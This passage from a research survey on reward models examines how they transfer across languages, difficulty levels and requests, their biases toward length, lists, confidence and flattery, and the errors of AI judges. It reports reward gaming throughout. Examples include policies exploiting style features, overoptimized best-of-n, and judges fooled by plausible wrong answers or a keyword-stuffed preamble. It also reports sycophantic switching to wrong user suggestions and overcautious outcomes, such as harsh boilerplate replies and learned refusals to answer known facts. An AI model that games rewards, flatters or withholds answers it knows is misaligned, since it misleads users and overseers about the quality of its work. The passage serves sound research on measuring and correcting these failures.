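Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, successfully used reward models trained on human judgments in one language to optimize policies in another. They tested summarization in six languages, with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and chat in three languages, with best-of-n only. Their findings contrast with LeVine and colleagues' results, which suggest that an English reward model would work poorly for optimizing a policy that writes Spanish.

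Native or advanced speakers preferred the optimized policy to the starting one, on more than 70% of prompts in the best cases. They judged only some of the language pairs, with 100 or 250 prompts for each, so Wu and colleagues also used two large language models as judges. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the optimized policy won 58.8% of comparisons on average over all 30 pairs of different languages. The win rate was 57.5% with a new reward model trained on data translated into the target language.

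The reward models were not very accurate. On chat, some did worse than a rule that judged responses by length alone. For summaries, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by the reward model's accuracy in the target language, and separately by how much the policy improved. The two rankings were barely correlated (0.1).

A weak reward model that ranks only 60% of pairs correctly can still be useful. Suppose that quality and the model's error are independent and normally distributed. The correlation between score and quality is then sin(0.1π) ≈ 0.31. The best of 16 responses scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, so its quality is about 0.31 × 1.77 ≈ 0.55 standard deviations above average. It beats a single random response about 65% of the time. By contrast, the reward model that overrated one worthless response in a thousand ranked 99.8% of pairs correctly, but made best-of-n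 useless at large n. A reward model's usefulness for optimization therefore depends on whether its errors are random or favor a particular kind of response.

This distinction may also explain why, in Wu and colleagues' study, a reward model trained in another language sometimes led to a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language. A Spanish reward model may have learned to overrate certain Spanish words, and a policy that writes Spanish can learn to use them. An English reward model may overrate certain English words, but a Spanish policy almost never writes those, so these errors would be harder to exploit.

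There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model and the text shared a language and 63% when they didn't. The policies also showed no clear relationship between KL divergence and win rate, so the study found no overoptimization to compare across languages.

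Training a reward model on two source languages brought no noticeable improvement over one. However, all the languages were relatively well represented in pretraining, and Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer on tasks where cultures differ on what makes a good answer.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People may be able to check solutions to easy math problems but not to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) imitated this situation in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, mostly with labels for whether each step was correct, and used them on levels 4 and 5. The labels recorded correctness rather than preference, and a valid step is valid for the same reasons at every level.

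The reward models helped most when the researchers combined them with voting. In weighted voting, the policy generates many solutions, the reward model's scores are summed for each final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. This did better than plain majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems, and better than best-of-n, which Sun and colleagues think may have overoptimized the reward model. Their explanation is plausible because a single overrated solution can win under best-of-n, but in weighted voting it would have to outscore whole groups of solutions.

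Reinforcement learning gave smaller gains on hard problems. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two collections of solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath. In the runs below, only the reward model supplied rewards for the hard problems.

| Policy | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K, after reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |
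| MetaMath, before | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, after reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, after iterative DPO | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The reported averages imply that the test contained about 260 hard problems, so reinforcement learning added about seven solved problems in the first case and three in the second. Training on easy problems alone, with rewards only for correct final answers, came within about two problems of both results. In the last row, the policy solved about 11 fewer hard problems after iterative DPO that included hard problems. Iterative DPO on easy problems alone raised the share of hard problems solved to 16.0%.

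The evidence from programming is stronger. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model only on introductory problems, then used it to choose the best of 16 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter policy. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from zero to three out of 100.

### When the request changes which answer is better

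In most of these tests, the better answer would be better for almost any reader. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the best answer depends on the request. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

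A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. Each response is best for a different one of the four prompts, so such a model would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best response a quarter of the time. Among the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, the highest pair accuracy was 70.0%, and the highest rate of picking the best response was 49.3%.

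The model with the highest pair accuracy was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs from many sources. When Zhou and Li rephrased a prompt in two ways without changing its meaning, this model ranked the responses the same way for all three versions only 58% of the time. Training on a large, varied dataset therefore didn't ensure that the model would adapt its scores to the request. The benchmark results also support Lin and colleagues' comparison of ordinary reward models with those implied by DPO. Among models that share the Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 base, the ordinary reward model judged 62.7% of pairs correctly and the one implied by DPO 55.4%.

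Because language models wrote all the tailored prompts and responses, the benchmark may not reflect how people phrase their wishes. Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the data by hand and did not train a policy against any of the reward models.

Creative writing poses a related problem because correctness doesn't settle which of two poems is better. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres. They removed responses with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and at least two of three trained annotators had to agree on which response was better. Four reward models that output a single score picked the preferred response 52.7% of the time on average, even though such models reach about 95% accuracy on objective tasks in RewardBench.

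Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors. Their averages fit this conclusion, but some of the details are less reliable. One of the four models reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far above what chance would produce. Two others have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The large swings between genres may be mostly noise. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs.

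The study also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. One reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, so the annotators' preferences were at least predictable. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so written reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem. One of the four single-score models had been built to judge mathematics, but the study didn't vary any model's training data, so it can't show whether low scores came from a lack of creative writing in the training pairs or from the difficulty of the task.

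### Conditions for transfer

The studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they changed:

| Study | Change between training and test | Accuracy on labels | Results after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit to news | Close to labelers' agreement | Good, but optimized on Reddit only |
| Clymer and colleagues | 69 varied shifts | Often good on extreme shifts, worse on probing ones | Not measured |
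| LeVine and colleagues | Translation, random words | Lower, mainly for changed responses | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | New datasets, prompts or responses | Lower, most of all for DPO's implied reward | Improved over two rounds |
| Wu and colleagues | Another language | Modest | Generally improved |
| Sun and colleagues | Easy to hard problems | Not the main measure | Improved with voting, mixed with training |
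| Zhou and Li | Requests for different styles | At most 70% | Not measured |
| Ying and colleagues | Creative writing | Near chance for most single-score models | Not measured |

Most of the clearest failures are in pair accuracy, and most of the successes after optimization come from short or mild optimization. The main exception is the drop under iterative DPO in mathematics. These experiments vary which subjects or languages the training pairs come from, rather than how many subjects a fixed number of pairs covers, so they don't show how much a more varied dataset of the same size would help.

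Reward models transferred successfully mainly where the same standard applied to the original and new data. People have similar reasons for valuing a faithful summary of a Reddit post or a news article, and for valuing a useful chat reply in English or Spanish. Transfer failed where the new comparison pairs separated qualities that usually go together, such as obeying an instruction and sounding helpful, or where the request changed which response was better.

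The distance between subjects predicted transfer less well. A reward model trained on either Python or US history judged the other well, although the two have little in common. But the reward model often failed to transfer from an ordinary instruction to the same instruction with a $100 bribe to disobey it, even though the prompts are nearly identical. Zhu and colleagues' definition of coverage fits this pattern, because it depends on which differences between responses the judges compared, not on how many subjects the prompts mention.

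## Length, tone and other style features mistaken for quality

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with preference in the training pairs but doesn't make a response better. Training pairs with a narrow range of styles can easily contain one. Suppose a developer collects two answers to every prompt, one from a strong model that writes 300 words under headings and one from a weak model that writes 80 words of plain text. The strong model is right more often, so judges usually prefer its answers. Length, headings and correctness all correlate with the preference labels, so a reward model can fit the labels by rewarding any of the three.

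During optimization, the policy exaggerates whichever rewarded property is easiest to change. For example, it can add headings to any answer more easily than it can correctly state facts it never learned.

Optimization can exaggerate a preference even when the reward model learned it accurately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, on which many open reward models were trained. When only one of the two responses was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points for lists. Suppose the starting policy writes lists in 20% of its answers, and these don't otherwise differ from the rest. The exact optimum under a KL penalty then raises the share of lists to 32% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1. Jargon was preferred 54.4% of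 the time, so a 20% share would grow to 23% with β = 1 and to 59% with β = 0.1.

Giving every response the same length and layout wouldn't solve the problem, because the labels would then contain no information about either property.

### Length

Length is the most familiar case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets, that reward models gave them higher scores, and that the optimized policies became more verbose. These findings fit the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy pads its answers, and the extremal variant, in which it writes at lengths that no training pair contained.

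A correlation between length and reward doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself, because longer answers may contain more useful information. To test for this bias, researchers have to change an answer's length while keeping its other qualities the same.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers to differ in one feature, which was length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o first answered a question, then rewrote the answer to add the feature. To add jargon, for example, it turned a simple sentence about exercise and blood pressure into a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten answers, not the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

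They used 100 questions for each feature and took the majority of three human judgments as the human preference for each pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

Averaged across the five features, the models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's label and −0.12 with the human label, which means the reward model tended to choose the altered response while people leaned slightly against it.

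The average combines features with very different results. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%, a clear bias toward length. For jargon the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%, so the models showed almost no preference about a feature that people disliked. Their choices differed from people's on just over half of the jargon pairs, about what one would expect if the two sets of choices were unrelated. Reward models may therefore fail on style by not learning what people dislike, as well as by learning preferences that people don't share.

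Lists were different because people chose them about as often as the models did. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. The questions were single sentences from Arena users, and a list often seems to suit those. Rewarding lists is therefore partly justified there, although a policy that turns every answer into a list would still use them too often.

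Reward models and people both chose flattering answers about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time.

Some of the measured disagreement is probably noise. Annotators agreed with one another on 72% to 86% of judgments, depending on the feature, and 100 pairs per feature is a small sample. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology, so the gap for that feature reflects the preferences of people who were looking for it.

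### Newer models that penalize long answers

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for length from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they succeeded. It examined five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

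The test used grade-school math problems, where an answer can become longer and remain correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

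| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, normal length | Correct solution preferred, expanded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at normal length, so its 83.7% only reflects a preference for the longer text. The four newer models have the opposite bias and were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less likely to prefer a correct solution after it was lengthened. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers.

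The lower scores may be partly deserved, because an 8-billion-parameter model could have added mistakes or repetition when it expanded the solutions. The newer models also don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a test with varied prompts, their scores rose with response length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though the longer responses there may be better. A single overall correlation would therefore miss cases where a reward model undervalues length on one kind of prompt while its scores rise with length on another.

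### Hedged answers and familiar phrasing

Fein and colleagues also tested how the reward models score expressions of doubt. They compared "The answer is X" with a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using multiple-choice questions from four datasets. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

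A direct correct answer is better than a hedged one, so some preference for directness is reasonable. But the preference mostly extended to wrong answers, where a hedge would at least warn the reader. On the math questions, the Skywork model based on Llama scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version only 0.7% of the time. Optimizing a policy against such a score favors confident wording whether or not its answers are right.

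A subtler feature is resemblance to a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how predictable 4,800 responses were to that model, compared with the median of the other nine. A high value means that the text resembles that model's writing specifically, and is not just ordinary prose. They then correlated this value with the reward.

The correlations were weak on average, with a magnitude of around 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of magnitude 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Squaring the larger values suggests that resemblance to one model's style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses rank. Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination of the reward. However, the responses came from 24 language models and weren't matched for quality, so some of the correlation could arise because certain models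 write better answers. If the effect is real, a policy that shares a favored style would start with a higher score than its answers deserve.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which style and correctness can conflict. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, math and code. For each prompt, language models wrote a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. In "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style. In "easy" pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs, the incorrect one does.

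In one example, a reward model scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct answer about superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which made it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The more elaborate response in a hard pair is wrong, so the usefulness of detail doesn't justify preferring it. The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models, and even a leading one reached only 46.6% accuracy on hard pairs. A model that relied only on style would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones, so a score near 50% on hard pairs means that the effects of style and correctness roughly cancel out, not that the model guessed.

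Liu and colleagues report much better results for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The next table shows their figures for six reward models. The last two columns are rough estimates of how much correctness and elaborate style each raise the score, assuming that the score gap between the two responses is normally distributed with the same spread in all three conditions. The estimates are in units of that spread.

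| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
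| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.65 | 0.39 |

Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.1% for the developers' earlier 27-billion-parameter model to 86.5% for their best standard V2 model. An experimental version that used more data reached 93.5%. The estimates suggest that most of the gain came from better detection of errors. Reducing the earlier model's style effect to 0.39 would alone have raised its accuracy on hard pairs to about 58%, while raising its correctness effect to 1.65 would alone have raised it to about 82%. A reward model can thus become more resistant to style without becoming much less sensitive to it.

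The Llama-based V2 model also lost accuracy on expanded math solutions in Fein and colleagues' test. A model can therefore be accurate on hard pairs and still be biased against long responses. This bias would even help on RM-Bench pairs where the wrong response is longer.

Lin and colleagues found that the reward models implied by DPO transferred less well to new data than ordinary reward models. On RM-Bench, however, the implied models did better. The training method that makes a reward model less sensitive to style may therefore not be the one that helps it transfer to new data.

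### Removing a direction from the reward model

Retraining on better data is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues do this by projection. The correction acts on h, the internal vector whose weighted sum is the score. To find the direction that represents length, the researchers average h over expanded correct solutions, subtract its average over normal ones, and scale the difference to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replace h with

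h − (p·h)p

before computing the score. Moving a response along p then no longer changes its reward.

After this correction, the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B preferred expanded correct solutions 81.4% of the time, up from 71.0%, and the Allen Institute model did so 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. The DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly its accuracy at normal length. The change for the Skywork model based on Llama was not statistically significant. A similar correction almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer. Combining the corrections for length, hedging and answer position lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

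Projection works well only if the direction contains little else of value. Suppose h has two components, correctness and length, with weights of 2 and 1. If p points purely along length, the correction sets the length weight to zero and leaves the correctness weight at 2. But if the longer examples were also more correct, p might be (0.6, 0.8). The weights then become 0.8 for correctness and −0.6 for length, so the reward model loses 60% of its sensitivity to correctness and starts to penalize length.

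Agreement with the user seems to be entangled in this way. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it in 24% to 63% of the cases where they had ranked the right answer first without a suggestion. Projection lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B on BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning tasks. But it also removed much of the benefit of correct suggestions. On questions that the model had originally got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 57.0% of the time before projection and 16.8% after. On math questions, projection raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model switched to wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

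Agreeing with a user is useful when the user is right, so a fixed penalty on agreement will be wrong for some prompts. Fein and colleagues argue that simple projection can't remove sensitivity to model style either, because it is mixed with content and depends on the prompt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added the comparisons that the training data lacked. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to prefer the other one. With 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error, and disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly. Because the feature always appears in the losing response of the new pairs, the reward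 model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it, which is wrong for lists because people liked them.

### Fixing one bias at a time

A series of imperfect corrections, first for length, then for confidence, then for flattery, may not bring steady progress. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that style features are correlated with one another, so removing the reward for one may lead the policy to exploit another.

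They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
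| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change. Even with the penalty, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues say confidence rose because hedges add length and reward models already score them low.

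The experiment clearly shows that the length penalty was harmful, but it is weaker evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have lowered accuracy directly by leaving less room to work out the facts, in which case the extra length was useful. This explanation also fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward model already undervalued long correct solutions in math.

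Length and flattery are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor flattery, although the measured rate of flattery didn't change significantly in the reinforcement learning experiment.

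The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every response is known. The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the test set, reward model and correction the same. One policy might shorten its answers by cutting padding and another by cutting hedges, which would lead to different outcomes with identical test scores. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to measure both true quality and the other style features in the optimized policy's responses.

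One published method corrects for length by estimating the typical reward at each response length and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models and found that it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before.

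The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough evidence to meet their standard for success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the researchers' own tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track the other style features. The standard is strict, and many of these corrections may have worked. Fein and colleagues' projection still improved results for four of five reward models when the researchers tested it with best-of-n.

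### Correcting several biases together

A more recent method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this criticism by choosing among several corrections. Each correction edits only the final weights that turn the vector h into a score. The method uses word counts and controlled rewrites to find directions for features such as length, confidence and flattery. For each feature, it then chooses the strongest edit that keeps accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the edits by how strongly the reward varies with each feature and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't need preference labels for the new responses.

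Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 58.7% with the single top-ranked edit and to 60.8% with several edits combined. Retraining with an existing method for reducing bias reached 56.8%. These results suggest that correcting several features together can improve accuracy more than correcting one. The unedited 1.7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 60.0% here, which independently supports the 59.7% its developers reported.

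The edited models still had substantial weaknesses. On a test the researchers built from Arena votes in which style and human preference conflict, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 18 points, from about 33% to about 51%, which is close to chance. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, no edited model exceeded 67%, far below the 86.5% that Skywork-Reward-V2's developers report for their best standard model. The edits reduce the effect of style, but they don't enable a reward model to detect errors it previously missed.

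Liu, Miao and colleagues also used an edited reward model for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting responses less verbose and less flattering, but comparable in quality. This test goes further than tests on fixed responses because it measures what the policy writes after optimization. However, Claude did not judge confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

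## Preferences labeled by AI judges

Reward models can learn to favor long or confident responses even from human labels. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the reward model also learns the judge's own mistakes as if they were human preferences.

### From instructions to a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how a language model labels a pair of responses. The judge's prompt opens with instructions, either a bare question about which response is better or detailed guidelines like those for human labelers, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. It then gives the user's prompt, the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and a closing line to elicit the preferred one. The researchers then rescale the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" so that they sum to one.

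In the stale bread example, if the correct answer comes first and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.08, the correct answer gets 0.72/0.80, or 90%. Because judges tend to favor one position, Lee and colleagues repeat the question with the order reversed and average the two results. If the correct answer gets 60% the second time, the final label is 75%. The reward model's loss on this pair is lowest at a score gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 75%. With a hard label, which records only the winner, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

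The judge can also write out its reasoning first. The researchers add this text to the prompt and then read the two probabilities as before. With the bare instructions, reasoning raised the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%.

Some developers instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Comparing two responses' scores would give a preference label, but rubric-based reinforcement learning uses the score directly as the reward, without a reward model trained on pairs.

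### Where the judge goes wrong

An AI judge's most basic source of error is limited knowledge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer measures how plausible a response looks, not whether it is correct. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading the response, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against AI judges on grade-school math problems and found that the responses that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions rather than elaborate tricks.

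An AI judge's knowledge depends partly on its size. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time, a smaller one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The smaller judges also had a stronger position bias. Developers can largely correct that bias by averaging the judge's results over both orders, since a judge that always favored the first position would then give each response 50%. They have no similarly simple way to correct a judge's mistaken beliefs about a subject such as medicine.

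Judges may also favor text from models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge it tested favored the policy trained on text from a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller policies and for certain types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. If a developer used the same family of models to write responses, label them and evaluate the result, some of the measured improvement could reflect this bias. Trained reward models show weaker signs of a similar bias.

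A judge's instructions can overfit to a narrow set of examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 software projects matched human labels 80% of the time on those projects, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. In the same system, an automatic optimizer raised its score by adding a fixed preamble that contributed nothing to the content but was full of keywords the judge scored highly.

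### Errors that don't average out

Two AI judges can agree with people equally often but damage a reward model by very different amounts. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time and the first judge reverses a random 20% of labels, the labels favor A 74% of the time. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still ranks higher. A second judge might always choose the worse answer in medicine, which makes up 20% of the pairs, and label all other pairs correctly. Its labels are also 80% correct, but the reward model learns to rank medical answers backwards, and more labels from this judge reinforce the error.

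Taking a majority vote among AI judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five err on the same pairs, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested both kinds of error. They trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", and used the grader's verdict directly as the reward. An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned 0.

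To produce errors without a pattern, the researchers built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned which wrong answers the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, the rate expected by chance. The grader's errors did harm only on the questions where they occurred.

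A judge's errors about one kind of question spread much further. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known. It still had most of this knowledge, because it named the right capital in 94% of these cases when the researchers prevented it from giving that reply.

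The judge in this example gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% chance of being correct, but the threshold for accepting an answer was above 98%. The researchers had set it so that the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers, to teach the policy to abstain. The judge therefore rejected nearly all answers in one category, even though it gave them a high chance of being correct.

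The judge's strictness explains part of the loss. When the researchers graded with the true answers and added random rejections until Llama abstained equally often, it still stopped answering 50% of the former-state capitals it had known. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, they copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand. Llama declined to name 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The overall rate of "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer monitoring that rate would not have noticed the difference.

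A majority vote of five judges didn't help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies lost 85% and 95% of the capitals in the two reported cases. The experiment used fairly small judges and short factual questions, with no reward model between judge and policy. Still, it shows directly that a few consistent errors can affect a whole category.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI labels only for harmlessness. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and added 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One language model wrote about three quarters of these prompts, and another wrote the responses. For each pair of responses, the judge received one of 16 principles at random, such as a request to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

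Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as significantly more harmless than policies trained on human labels. However, they were told to prefer answers that explain the harm over evasive ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the scores of an earlier policy trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels.

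With too much training, the policies responded too harshly to harmful questions, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting. The reassurance may suit a reader in distress, but it is out of place in an answer about whether terrorist attacks can be justified.

Bai and colleagues found several remedies for overoptimization, which they judged mainly by reading the responses. They rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and used many principles rather than one. They also changed the labels from judges that reason before choosing. Such a judge usually ends up almost certain, and a 99% label trains the reward model toward a score gap of 4.6 between the two responses. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest target gap to 0.4. Without the limit,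 the policies learned more extreme responses. The limit doesn't correct a judge's wrong choice, but the reward model learns that choice less strongly.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee and colleagues provide the main evidence for AI labels. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model, then optimized the same small starting policy against each. People who hadn't supplied the training labels ranked the responses. They also tested a judge the same size as the policy, and a direct method in which a small judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning.

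| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Small judge preferred to starting policy | 68% | – |
| Direct ratings preferred to starting policy | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table is statistically significant. On prompts that invite harmful answers, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before training on either. Both kinds of feedback led to longer responses, but both trained policies still beat the starting policy after the researchers controlled for length.

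The small judge agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, yet the policy trained with it did almost as well as the one trained with the large judge. This fits the argument about random errors. Averaging over both orders may also have turned many of the small judge's position errors into near-ties, which have little effect on training.

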